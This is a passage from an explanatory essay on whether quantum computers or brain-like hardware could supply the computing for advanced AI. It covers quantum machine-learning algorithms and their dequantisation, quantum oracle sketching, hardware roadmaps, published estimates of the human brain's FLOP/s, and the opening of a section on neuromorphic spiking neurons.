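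Quanta Magazine (2018) reported Lloyd's estimate that 60 qubits could encode as much data as humanity produces in a year. But the computer must first load the data into the qubits. If the data are a billion numbers with no pattern, it must read each one at least once, which takes a billion steps and cancels the advantage. Many proposals assume a quantum memory that can load all the numbers at once. Huang and colleagues note that the best known error-corrected designs for such a memory generally need resources in proportion to the amount of data, so the advantage can disappear there too.

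Hoefler and colleagues assumed their quantum computer could read a billion bits a second. At that rate, reading 100 billion 8-bit parameters would take more than 13 minutes, while a GB300 needs about 0.0125 seconds.

Getting answers out is just as hard. The solution to a billion equations is also held in the amplitudes of 30 qubits, and by Holevo's theorem, measuring them yields at most 30 bits. The algorithm is useful for finding a single summary of the solution, such as the total heat given off by part of an electrical network. A summary isn't enough to train a neural network, because training requires a separate correction for every parameter.

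These conditions may explain why the algorithm has so few convincing uses. In a December 2025 review quoted by the newsletter GTTP, Babbush and colleagues said they knew of no paper that identified a promising real-world use with more than a quadratic speedup, though over 4,000 papers had cited the algorithm.

### Tang's algorithm

For a while, recommending products looked like a good use for quantum computers. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash described a quantum algorithm that picks good recommendations from a table with a row for each customer and a column for each product. It assumes that customers' tastes follow a small number of patterns and that a tree-shaped data structure already holds the table. Its running time grows only with the logarithm of the table's size, and every ordinary algorithm known at the time was exponentially slower.

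Scott Aaronson asked an undergraduate, Ewin Tang, to prove that no ordinary algorithm could keep up with a quantum algorithm for making recommendations, but Tang found one that could. Aaronson announced the result in 2018, when Tang was 18, in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*. Dequantisation means finding an ordinary algorithm that removes most of a quantum algorithm's supposed advantage.

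Huang and colleagues illustrate the trick with a simpler problem. The task is to estimate the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ for two long lists of numbers, x and y, each scaled so that its squares add up to 1. This sum measures how similar the lists are. A quantum computer with both lists loaded can estimate it quickly, however long they are. An ordinary computer can too, if it can pick entries at random, choosing entry i with probability xᵢ². It calculates yᵢ/xᵢ for each pick and averages the results. The average tends towards the sum of xᵢ² × yᵢ/xᵢ, which equals the sum of xᵢyᵢ. About 10,000 picks give an error of around 0.01, whether the lists have a thousand entries or a trillion.

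The tree that lets a quantum computer load the table quickly also lets an ordinary computer pick entries in this way. Much of the apparent quantum speedup therefore came from the data structure. Tang and others later dequantised algorithms for several other machine-learning tasks.

Kerenidis (2026), in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning*, points out that a polynomial speedup often remains, sometimes a large one, and that the dequantised algorithms seem slower in practice than the methods people already use. Both points are fair, but a polynomial speedup still has to overcome a handicap of ten or more orders of magnitude. Tang's method also doesn't apply to every system of equations. The 2009 algorithm keeps its exponential advantage for tables that are mostly zeros, unless ordinary computers can efficiently solve everything that quantum computers can.

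### Quantum neural networks and flat landscapes

Other researchers have tried to build the neural network itself from qubits. Its parameters are mostly angles that set how far each operation turns a qubit. An ordinary computer uses measurements of the circuit's output to adjust the angles little by little, much as in normal training.

To make an adjustment, the trainer needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as a parameter changes. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed that in large circuits with random starting angles, nearly all gradients are close to zero and shrink exponentially as qubits are added. Researchers call such a flat region a barren plateau. Because measurements give random results, an estimate from M runs of the circuit has an error of about 1/√M. If a typical gradient in a 50-qubit circuit is 2⁻²⁵, detecting it for one adjustment takes about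 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, runs, which would last about 36,000 years at a thousand runs a second.

Even without a plateau, the usual method of training a quantum network needs two different circuits for every parameter, so a network with 100 billion parameters would need 200 billion circuits for each adjustment. Ordinary networks compute all their gradients together, with about twice the work of running the network once.

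Circuits with more structure can avoid the plateaus, but ordinary computers can often simulate those circuits. In *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions*, Masot-Llima, Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2025) add that an ordinary model that can represent all the same functions can sometimes be trained in the circuit's place, so simulation isn't always necessary.

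In October 2026 Kerenidis proposed circuits that should avoid both problems. Their gradients shrink only as a power of the circuit's size, and how hard they are to simulate depends on k, the number of particles in the circuit. At k = 100, the best known ordinary method needs about 10¹⁵ operations for each output, which would take one H100 roughly a second, so the advantage at this size is small. At k = 120, each output would take a large supercomputer more than a second. Kerenidis, who works for the company Quantum Signals, writes that only trials on real machines can show whether such circuits learn anything useful.

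The trials so far are small. The University of Maryland reported in July 2026 that physicists had run a simple neural network on several kinds of quantum computer. According to SciTechDaily, one team used a 20-qubit machine for one stage of a program that predicts chaotic motion, and claimed a practical quantum advantage. A laptop can easily simulate 20 qubits, which have only about a million amplitudes, so the method may be good but doesn't yet need a quantum computer.

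In *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning*, Chang and Cerezo (2025) conclude that the field's true capabilities are still unknown after more than three decades of research. They find the best evidence of an advantage where the data are themselves quantum, as when a quantum computer analyses the output of a physics experiment. For ordinary data, the proven advantages they list are for contrived tasks. Nathan Killoran of the quantum computing company Xanadu told Scientific American that ordinary machine learning is so powerful and well financed that quantum machines may struggle to replace it.

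### Quantum oracle sketching

In April 2026, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues published *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*. They found a way to load ordinary data without a quantum memory, and proved that it exponentially reduces the memory needed for common machine-learning tasks.

Many quantum algorithms access data through an oracle, an operation that acts on every entry in a superposition. For example, the code test in Grover's search reverses the sign of the right code's amplitude and leaves the others alone. Amplitudes are complex numbers, which have a direction as well as a size, and turning one through 180° reverses its sign. Quantum oracle sketching builds an oracle from a stream of ordinary data. When an entry arrives, the computer turns the matching amplitude by a tiny angle and then discards the entry.

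If 4,000 samples are drawn at random from the four codes in the earlier example, each code comes up about 1,000 times. If the computer turns the right code's amplitude by 0.18° each time that code comes up, the turns add up to about 180°. The total varies by about 5° due to chance, and using more samples with smaller turns reduces this variation.

This approach needs a large number of samples. An algorithm that uses the oracle Q times needs fresh samples for each use, and each use must be Q times as accurate to keep the total error at ε. For N entries, this takes about NQ²/ε samples, and Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can improve on the Q². A million yes-or-no entries, 100 uses and an error of 0.1 would require 10¹¹ samples, ignoring constant factors, which would take three years to collect at a thousand samples a second. An ordinary computer could store the million entries in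 125 kilobytes.

The theorems cover three tasks:

| Task | What the computer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear systems | Estimate a summary of the solution to many equations | Heat given off in an electrical network |
| Linear classification | Choose between two labels using a weighted sum of features | Whether a film review is favourable |
| Dimension reduction | Find the direction in which the data vary most | Telling types of blood cell apart by gene activity |

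For linear systems with N unknowns, the quantum computer needs about N samples and a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log N. An ordinary computer given the same number of samples needs memory almost in proportion to N, and even N^0.99 is too little. The other two theorems give the same kind of result in terms of the number of features. If the data keep changing while the underlying answer stays roughly the same, an ordinary computer with too little memory can't compensate with more samples unless their number grows faster than any power of N. The proofs assume only that quantum mechanics is correct, not that quantum computers are faster than ordinary ones.

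The lower bound on an ordinary computer's memory comes from counting the bits it can carry through the data. Zhao and colleagues construct data in which each useful fact is spread over a block of N noisy samples, so the computer has to carry information from one block to the next. With S bits of memory and M samples, it can carry at most about S × M/N bits in total. If a task requires Q_C lookups on an ordinary computer and Q on a quantum one, the quantum computer uses about NQ² samples, and an ordinary computer with the same number of samples needs at least about Q_C/Q² bits of memory. For a problem called forrelation, which asks how closely one list matches a transformed version of another, Q is a small constant and Q_C is nearly N, so the ordinary computer needs nearly N bits. For blind search, Q_C is N and Q is √N, so the bound is about 1 bit and this argument shows no memory saving from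 Grover's quadratic speedup.

Zhao and colleagues developed a measurement method to read out the answers. It produces a small ordinary model that can label new examples without the quantum computer. The method doesn't violate Holevo's theorem, because the model contains only the few facts that the task requires.

### The tests on film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and on gene activity in about 68,000 blood cells. They compared how much memory different methods needed to reach the same accuracy, counting logical qubits for the quantum computer and stored numbers for ordinary ones. The quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. Ordinary methods needed about 10,000 times as much memory if they processed the data as a stream, and about a million times as much if they stored all of it. Results were similar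 for two other datasets, one of newsgroup posts and one of chemical compounds.

For N reviews with D different words, where no row or column of the table has more than s non-zero entries, the computer needs 2 log₂(N + 2D) + log₂(s + 1) + 3 qubits, with each logarithm rounded up. With 50,000 reviews, 100,000 words and s = 30,000, it needs 36 + 15 + 3 = 54 qubits. Doubling N, D and s adds only three more.

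The quantum method provably reaches the exact solution if it has enough samples, so Zhao and colleagues calculated that solution directly on ordinary computers. They did not use a quantum computer or simulate the 60-qubit circuits, which would have been too demanding to simulate. They also gave every method as much time and data as it needed, so the tests don't measure speed.

Although the ratios are large, the amount of memory saved is small. Four to six orders of magnitude above 60 is 600,000 to 60 million stored numbers, or 2.4 to 240 megabytes at four bytes each, which any phone can hold. The advantage would matter in practice only for far larger datasets. In *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, published on Quantum Frontiers, Zhao writes that 300 logical qubits could outperform an ordinary computer made from every atom in the observable universe, but adds that this would need data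 and processing time on the same scale.

In theory, an ordinary computer with enough memory to hold the data is about as fast as a quantum computer, and Zhao and colleagues accept that it may be faster in practice because its gates are quicker. The proved gain is therefore in memory, for three tasks from traditional machine learning, and not in the speed of training large neural networks. Zhao writes that the results don't yet imply any immediate use for large language models.

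GTTP makes the same point about memory. The result doesn't show how much memory a language model needs, so it shouldn't be read as a remedy for AI companies' shortage of memory chips. The newsletter also objects that the tests used general-purpose methods for comparison rather than ones tuned to each dataset. Zhao and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that any ordinary method that works on all suitable data must also handle the hard cases in their proof. That is true, but a company needs a method to work only on its own data, and film reviews may be much easier than the hard cases. Adding adaptive methods, which learn which words to track, raised the ordinary side's accuracy by up to seven percentage points at medium memory sizes but didn't close the gap.

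Hagar, in *Quantum Computers Could Revolutionize AI*, complains that the paper extrapolates its savings while ignoring an "exponential runtime overhead". The current version instead describes the overhead as roughly N. Both descriptions refer to the same overhead, because loading N entries takes at least N steps and N is exponential in the number of qubits. Hagar is right that the result saves space but not time, and that it depends on a machine nobody has built.

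The most natural use would be processing a stream of data too large to store. In Rambler's *Теоретики доказали преимущества квантовых компьютеров в системах ИИ*, Vedran Dunjko of Leiden University suggests experiments such as the Large Hadron Collider, which discards most of its data, but he warns that many AI tasks will stay in ordinary data centres. The collider produces petabytes an hour, and one petabyte an hour is about 2 × 10¹² bits a second. A quantum computer that takes ten microseconds per operation could do only 10⁵ operations a second. Zhao and colleagues hope to do many of the small turns in parallel, which would help, but the data rate is seven orders of magnitude higher than the operation rate.

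*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) describes further difficulties. The qubits have to hold their state until the whole data stream has been processed. New data must also control a calculation that is already running, but most quantum computers accept only complete programs. Turning one amplitude can take many elementary gates. To match DNA sequences, Markidis tried preparing the whole circuit in advance, but the circuits were still too long for today's machines, and storing them gives up the guaranteed memory saving.

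### Quantum hardware in late 2026

The number of reliable operations a quantum computer can do before an error ruins the result matters as much as its number of qubits. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates what different numbers of operations would make possible:

| Operations | Likely uses |
|---|---|
| 10³ to 10⁶ | Demonstrations that ordinary computers can't check |
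| 10⁶ to 10⁹ | Certified random numbers and some simulations of quantum systems |
| 10⁹ to 10¹² | Chemistry, materials, code-breaking and perhaps optimisation |

Recent experiments in which a quantum computer outperformed ordinary ones used a few thousand operations. Broad practical use would require about a million times as many.

Google's Willow chip showed in 2024 that error correction works as theory predicts. It stored one logical qubit in 101 of its 105 physical qubits, with about one error every 700 correction cycles of roughly a microsecond each. Each step up in the size of the code roughly halved the error rate. If that continued, reducing errors to one in a billion cycles would take about 4,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, or 240,000 for the 60 logical qubits in Zhao's tests. That agrees with Hagar's figure of hundreds of thousands, though better physical qubits would reduce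 the number needed.

Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers from charged atoms, has encoded more logical qubits in fewer physical ones. Its Helios machine, launched in November 2025, encoded 48 logical qubits in 98 physical qubits, with an error in about one of every 1,300 two-qubit physical operations. That is close to 60 logical qubits, but with only about two physical qubits for each logical one, errors would limit the machine to far fewer operations than Zhao's algorithm would need. GTTP wrote in April 2026 that no machine yet had 60 fully fault-tolerant logical qubits.

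A quantum computer's speed depends on its hardware. A logical operation should take around ten microseconds on superconducting chips such as Google's, and perhaps a millisecond on machines that use atoms or ions. A calculation with 10⁹ operations in sequence would therefore take about three hours on a superconducting machine and twelve days on an atom or ion machine. With 10¹² operations, it would take about four months and 32 years, respectively.

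In its 2025 roadmap, IBM promised a machine with 200 logical qubits and 10⁸ operations in 2029, and one with 2,000 logical qubits and 10⁹ operations in 2033 or later. The first would suit some simulations, and the second would barely meet the requirements for chemistry and code-breaking. IonQ promised at least 40,000 logical qubits by 2030 in its roadmap of the same year. Companies also use roadmaps for marketing, and IonQ's machines would have to grow by several orders of magnitude in five years to meet its target.

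Some forecasts have become more optimistic since then. Hsin-Yuan Huang, one of Zhao's co-authors and the technical head of the start-up Oratomic, told Rambler's source that a machine with 60 logical qubits is realistic by the end of the decade. Hagar thinks such machines are decades away. Progress since 2024 fits Huang's date better, although he has a company to promote.

*A Framework for Quantum Advantage* (2025), which involved IBM and Pasqal, predicted credible evidence of an advantage within two years. One candidate came in September 2026. РБК-Україна's *Межа можливостей ПК* describes an experiment on Quantinuum's H2, an earlier machine. Someone secretly divides all possible strings of bits into two equal groups, and the computer must turn a sample from one group into a member of the other. An ordinary computer receives one string and can only guess, while the quantum computer receives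 a superposition of the whole group. It replaces each amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the mean amplitude, as in the last step of Grover's search. This moves the superposition to the other group. The experiment used up to 55 qubits and outperformed the best ordinary methods with strings of 37 bits. The task is artificial and depends on receiving the data in quantum form.

### Indirect routes

Quantum computers may do more for AI by helping to design better chips. In the ETH Board's *For very small problem sizes a classical computer is faster*, Hoefler lists studying materials whose properties depend on quantum effects among the most promising uses. For these problems, the speedup can be exponential, and the description of a molecule or crystal is short, so loading it takes little time. Reading out the answer is also easier, because researchers usually want only a few numbers, such as an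 energy.

Better materials could bring ordinary chips closer to their limits. For example, a transistor that switched reliably at a much lower voltage would waste far less energy in the wires, and a quantum computer might help find a suitable material. But ordinary computers already simulate many materials well, and AI models trained on those simulations have proposed large numbers of new ones. Quantum computers would help most with materials whose electrons interact so strongly that ordinary methods fail.

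A new material also takes years to get from discovery to production. Chipmakers began serious work on hafnium-based insulators in the 1990s, and Intel first sold processors containing them in 2007. If quantum computers become useful for chemistry in the early 2030s and a new material takes as long to reach factories, chips containing it would arrive in the 2040s, about when ordinary chips may stop becoming more efficient.

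AI is also already helping quantum computing. In 2024 Google presented AlphaQubit, a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. It made about 6% fewer mistakes than the most accurate earlier method, though it was too slow to keep up with a superconducting chip.

*AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports a larger contribution from AI at Oratomic. Quantum computers made from atoms usually need 100 to 1,000 atoms for each logical qubit. Oratomic's design needs about three, but some of its key algorithms initially performed about 1,000 times too poorly for the design to work. Huang gave the problem to OpenEvolve, a program that uses language models to propose changes, keeps the best and repeats. It tried thousands of ideas and combined earlier results in a way that made the design workable. The team then spent months checking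 the algorithm. Huang thinks they would have tried a few ideas and given up without AI. John Preskill, another member of the team, said people still led the research by asking the right questions.

The design exists only on paper. Jeff Thompson, a Princeton physicist who runs a competing company, said that many of its assumptions are untested and that it is "very easy" to shrink a quantum computer by assuming better qubits. If the design works, 60 logical qubits would take hundreds of atoms instead of thousands, and laboratories have already trapped more than 6,000 atoms in a single array. The design would bring useful quantum computers closer, but it wouldn't make them any better at training neural networks. They could speed up AI in return mainly by helping to develop new materials and chips made from them, and each round of that process takes years.

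## How much computing does a human brain do?

The human brain is the one proven example of general intelligence, so its computing power is a natural starting point for estimating how much AGI requires. It runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 chip draws 700. If ordinary chips can do as much computing as a brain, a shortage of computing power can't rule out AGI, although people may still not know how to write the software.

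Published estimates range from 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations a second. The upper figure is what it might take to simulate the random behaviour of every molecule in the brain. Carlsmith (2020) collected these estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and consulted more than 30 experts to narrow the range.

### Counting spikes

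The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fibre to junctions called synapses, where it releases chemicals that make the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Each synapse has a strength that changes as the brain learns, much like a parameter in an artificial neural network.

The most common estimate multiplies the number of synapses by how often spikes reach each one and by the arithmetic needed to simulate each arrival. Carlsmith assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per arrival, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

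Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second, and Kurzweil used 200 in 1999. Neurons can fire that fast in bursts, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain that rate on average. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons fired an average of 1.8 times a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and at 13 times a second they would use more than the whole body. He estimated that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire an average of 0.16 times a second.

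The low figure of one FLOP treats a spike's arrival as a single addition of the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. One study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. The higher figures allow for learning and for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, to which one engineer allotted 40 FLOP.

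This method leaves out most of what happens inside a neuron. Carlsmith justifies this by arguing that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore omit the rest.

### Copying a function, and the energy bound

Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, takes 10⁹ calculations a second. He multiplied this by 100,000 for the whole brain and got 10¹⁴. Kurzweil used a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The simulation needed 10⁸ calculations a second, or 10⁴ per neuron, which comes to 10¹⁵ for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons.

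These results agree well with the synapse count, but Carlsmith gives them less weight. The retina may not be typical of the brain, a program may not copy everything the tissue does, and some artificial networks trained to imitate retinal neurons suggest higher numbers.

The brain's energy supply can be used to estimate an upper limit on its computing. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit, so the brain's 20 watts allow at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and a computer can imitate each step with one operation, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. Neither assumption is certain. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks it unlikely that matching the brain would take more than this.

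The true figure is probably far below the ceiling. In 1998, Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy for the information they handle. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶, close to the range from counting spikes. This check is rough because a bit of information isn't the same as a FLOP.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. His training is in philosophy, and he warns that the experts willing to talk to him may have favoured low estimates. He also has little neuroscience to build on. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm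 across a wide range of situations.

### Dettmers and the chemistry of a neuron

Dettmers (2015) estimated a lower bound of 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's middle figure. In his essay's subtitle, he described the singularity as "nowhere near".

The argument begins with dendrites, the branching fibres that carry most of a neuron's synapses. Simple models treat them as passive cables. Researchers had known for some years that dendrites also produce spikes of their own, which amplify signals on neighbouring branches. In 2013, better measurements showed that these spikes matter for processing information, and in the visual system they seem to help with recognising objects. Dettmers therefore modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network, the type of artificial network then used for recognising images. The whole-brain figure comes from this product:

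86 billion neurons × 200 time steps a second × (10,000 synapses × 5 recent steps) × (250 dendrite branches × 5 recent steps)

He then compared the result with the fastest supercomputer of the day, Tianhe-2, which reached 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on a benchmark chosen to resemble practical work. Closing the gap would take 21 doublings. Computers would get there by 2037 at the fastest rate he considered, by 2053 with a doubling every 1.8 years, and by 2078 with one every three years. Because he had left so much out, he thought a date beyond 2100 was possible.

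In *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues against multiplying the number of synapses by the number of branches. That method counts a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, though in nearly all pairings the synapse sits on a different branch. A program could work out the effect of each synapse once, then combine the results branch by branch. That takes about 10,000 + 250 operations instead of 10,000 × 250, or about 240 times fewer. The program could also store the neuron's current state and update it, rather than go back over pairs of past moments, which would reduce the count by up to another factor of 25. Most synapses are silent at any given moment, and skipping them would reduce it by roughly another factor of 10.

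Byrnes estimated that Dettmers had overcounted by a total factor of about 50,000. Correcting for this brings Dettmers's figure down to 2 × 10¹⁶, inside Carlsmith's range, though Byrnes stressed that he was criticising one number, not offering his own. In December 2025 he said he was more confident in this criticism than ever. The criticism is convincing because it needs no new facts about the brain. Byrnes accepts Dettmers's picture of a neuron and calculates the same thing with less computation.

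The remaining difference between them is how much of a neuron's chemistry counts as useful computation. A cell contains about 10 billion proteins. Some alter synapses, and others switch genes on and off, which changes the proteins the cell makes next. Dettmers left all this out of his estimate because nobody could model it, but he believes it adds orders of magnitude. He argues that brains use so much energy that natural selection must have optimised them heavily, so their complexity probably serves a purpose. He calls it naive to expect general intelligence from much less.

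Byrnes replies that biology often does simple things in complicated ways. Neurons need an intricate circuit to produce a steady rhythm, which a programmer can produce with one line of code containing a sine function. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he also gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, PCs running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to play its games, but a perfect imitation took a 3-gigahertz PC. In 2011, a program that simulates individual transistors was too slow to run even the 1972 game *Pong* at its proper speed. If neurons are like this, most of the computing required to simulate them goes to details that the brain's algorithms don't need.

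Much of the chemistry is also slow. Dettmers himself writes that it deals with demands lasting from minutes to hours. If a summary of each neuron's chemistry were updated once a minute, and each update took 100,000 operations, 86 billion neurons would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which would hardly change Carlsmith's middle estimate. The computing needed becomes enormous only if a model has to follow individual molecules. Henry Markram, who led a large European brain simulation project, estimated that this would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. A reader of Byrnes's reply suggested that Dettmers's analysis makes more sense for whole brain emulation (copying a particular brain in detail) than for AGI.

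The energy ceiling also counts against Dettmers's estimate, because his lower bound is within a factor of about six of it. Chemistry could not add several more orders of magnitude unless the brain computes without erasing bits. If each operation erases ten bits, as Davidson and colleagues assumed for chips, the ceiling falls to 7 × 10²⁰, which is below his lower bound.

None of this proves that the chemistry is irrelevant. Dettmers has since gone further, writing that AGI "will be physically impossible with classical computers". But his argument requires the chemistry to do a lot of fast computation that no simpler method could replace, and he offers no direct evidence that it does.

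### Is the brain already close to the limit?

If evolution has brought the brain close to the physical limits of efficiency, machines that match human ability will also be near those limits and will have little room for rapid gains afterwards. If the brain is wasteful, hardware could go far beyond it. Yudkowsky thinks the brain is wasteful, and has written that it is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows.

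Jacob Cannell, an engineer who works on AI and graphics hardware, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the efficiency limit for its size. He puts the energy needed for a reliable bit close to 1 electronvolt, in brains as in transistors, which is far above the Landauer limit of about 0.02. Synapses also work with graded signals, and Cannell calculates that using them to multiply with 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles at 0.1 electronvolts each. The minimum power is then about 0.16 watts for 10¹⁴ multiplications a second, or 1.6 watts for 10¹⁵. Sending signals along the brain's wiring needs up to another watt. Cannell puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts.

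In a follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he uses this to argue against Yudkowsky. Ten watts spread over 10¹⁴ operations a second is about 600,000 electronvolts per operation. A million-fold improvement in energy efficiency would leave less than 1 electronvolt for a whole multiplication, too little for even one reliable bit in a conventional machine.

DaemonicSigil's reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, argues that a machine can recover most of the large amount of energy needed to hold a bit reliably, and that only the Landauer minimum has to become heat. A machine can also multiply digitally instead of using graded signals. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers this way could in principle dissipate less than 0.32 electronvolts, about 30,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space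 carries its data without using any.

Cannell replied that he had always meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of each signal into heat, and conceded that he should say so every time. DaemonicSigil is right about the thermodynamics. The slow progress of reversible computing somewhat supports Cannell's narrower claim, which is about engineering.

How efficient the brain looks also depends on how much computing it does. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about three times as many as NVIDIA's Rubin chip manages with 4-bit numbers. The limit that Ho and colleagues calculated for 4-bit work on CMOS chips is almost 100 times higher than the brain's figure. If the brain does only 10¹³ FLOP/s, Rubin is already about 30 times as efficient. If it does 10¹⁷, the brain is right at the CMOS limit. (The CMOS figure leaves out memory and long wires, which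 Cannell includes, so the comparison flatters chips.)

Machines could surpass the human brain even if it were perfectly efficient. Cannell explains the brain's slow signals, which travel about a million times more slowly than those in a chip, as a way of saving energy. The brain also has to fit in a skull, stay cool and run on energy from food. A data centre can use a gigawatt, enough to power 50 million brains, and its owners can add more chips.

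### Chips, data centres and lifetimes

One NVIDIA GB300 can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, can do about 1.5 × 10²¹. At peak speed they compare with the brain as follows:

| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | GB300s needed to match it | Brains that Colossus 2 could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹³ | 0.004 | 150 million |
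| Carlsmith, middle | 10¹⁵ | 0.4 | 1.5 million |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁷ | 40 | 15,000 |
| Dettmers, lower bound | 1.075 × 10²¹ | 430,000 | 1.4 |

So one data centre's theoretical peak has already passed even Dettmers's figure, 11 years before the earliest of his dates. In practice, running at 20% to 30% of peak, it would reach between a quarter and half of his figure. He was forecasting performance on a harder benchmark that uses more precise numbers, but he expected AI to run even less efficiently than that benchmark. He also didn't foresee a company giving one site the computing power of 1.5 million H100s.

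A single chip may have too little memory to match a brain. If 10¹⁴ synapses store about 5 bits each, the brain holds some 60 terabytes, which would fill more than 200 GB300s. Cannell argued that the GPUs of 2021 could do enough arithmetic for a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory. Byrnes thinks the useful knowledge in those synapses takes up far less space. He first guessed 10 gigabytes, then raised it to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Even 100 gigabytes would fit in one GB300. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a high-end gaming PC of 2023, at about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, could run an AI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. This claim is much bolder than anything in Carlsmith's report because it assumes that someone finds algorithms at least as good as the brain's.

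The same comparison works for learning. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 32.

| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in 32 years | Lifetimes in Grok 4's training (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 |
| 1.075 × 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.0005 |

By the middle estimate, Colossus 2 could do a lifetime's computing in under 40 minutes at 30% of its peak. Cannell estimated that a lifetime takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and that GPUs would need about ten times as much because they handle the brain's sparse, memory-heavy calculations badly. Grok 4's training also exceeded that range. By Dettmers's figure, however, a lifetime of learning would take five times as much computing as the largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

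If the middle estimate is right, today's models have used hundreds of times as much computing as a person's brain does in a lifetime, yet they still learn many things less efficiently than people do. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about 5 million games of Go during training, far more than any human player could. People may learn more efficiently partly because evolution shaped the brain's wiring and learning rules over hundreds of millions of years, which the lifetime figure leaves out.

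### Why a brain's computing power isn't a minimum

Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs from a single existing bridge. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but someone else might build one with far fewer. Similarly, a machine may need less computing than the brain because it uses quite different algorithms. Programs with fewer than 50 million parameters play chess better than any person, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. People may use their brains more efficiently for science than for chess, but nobody knows by how much.

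The estimates also don't measure how hard it is to find the right algorithm. A computer could use 10²⁴ FLOP to produce a capable mind, a weather forecast or noise, depending on the algorithm. If researchers miss some principle that makes brains efficient, they may need much more computing than the brain uses.

To show that AGI is impossible on ordinary hardware, a sceptic would need to find a minimum amount of computing that every algorithm for it requires, and simulating a brain can't establish one. A reader of *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* suggested asking instead how fast a person can simulate a computer. A person with pencil and paper can do perhaps one simple sum every few seconds, so a machine that can do everything a person can must be at least that fast. This minimum is valid, but every computer ever sold already meets it.

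## Could chips modelled on the brain go further than ordinary ones?

Neural networks are named after the brain, but they are software, and nearly all run on ordinary chips. Neuromorphic hardware instead copies the brain in its circuits. A GPU can simulate brain-like neurons, and some neuromorphic chips run the same language models as GPUs.

Designers of brain-inspired chips hope to save energy, since the brain runs on 20 watts. They have borrowed three of the brain's features: neurons that signal only occasionally, memory placed beside the processing units, and arithmetic done with electric currents instead of binary numbers. Many chips have only one or two of these.

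### Neurons that are mostly silent

In an ordinary neural network, every unit passes on a number at every step, even if the number is zero. A spiking neuron sends nothing until its inputs push it past a threshold. The standard model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ dV/dt = −V + RI

Here V is the neuron's voltage above its resting level, I is the incoming current, R is the resistance, and τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks away. When V reaches the threshold, the neuron sends a spike and V returns to zero.

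Digital chips calculate this in short time steps. If τ is 10 milliseconds and each step lasts one, the neuron loses a tenth of its voltage per step. Suppose each arriving spike adds 0.4 and the threshold is 1:

| Millisecond | Left after leaking | Added by a spike | Voltage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | Silent |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.76 | Silent |
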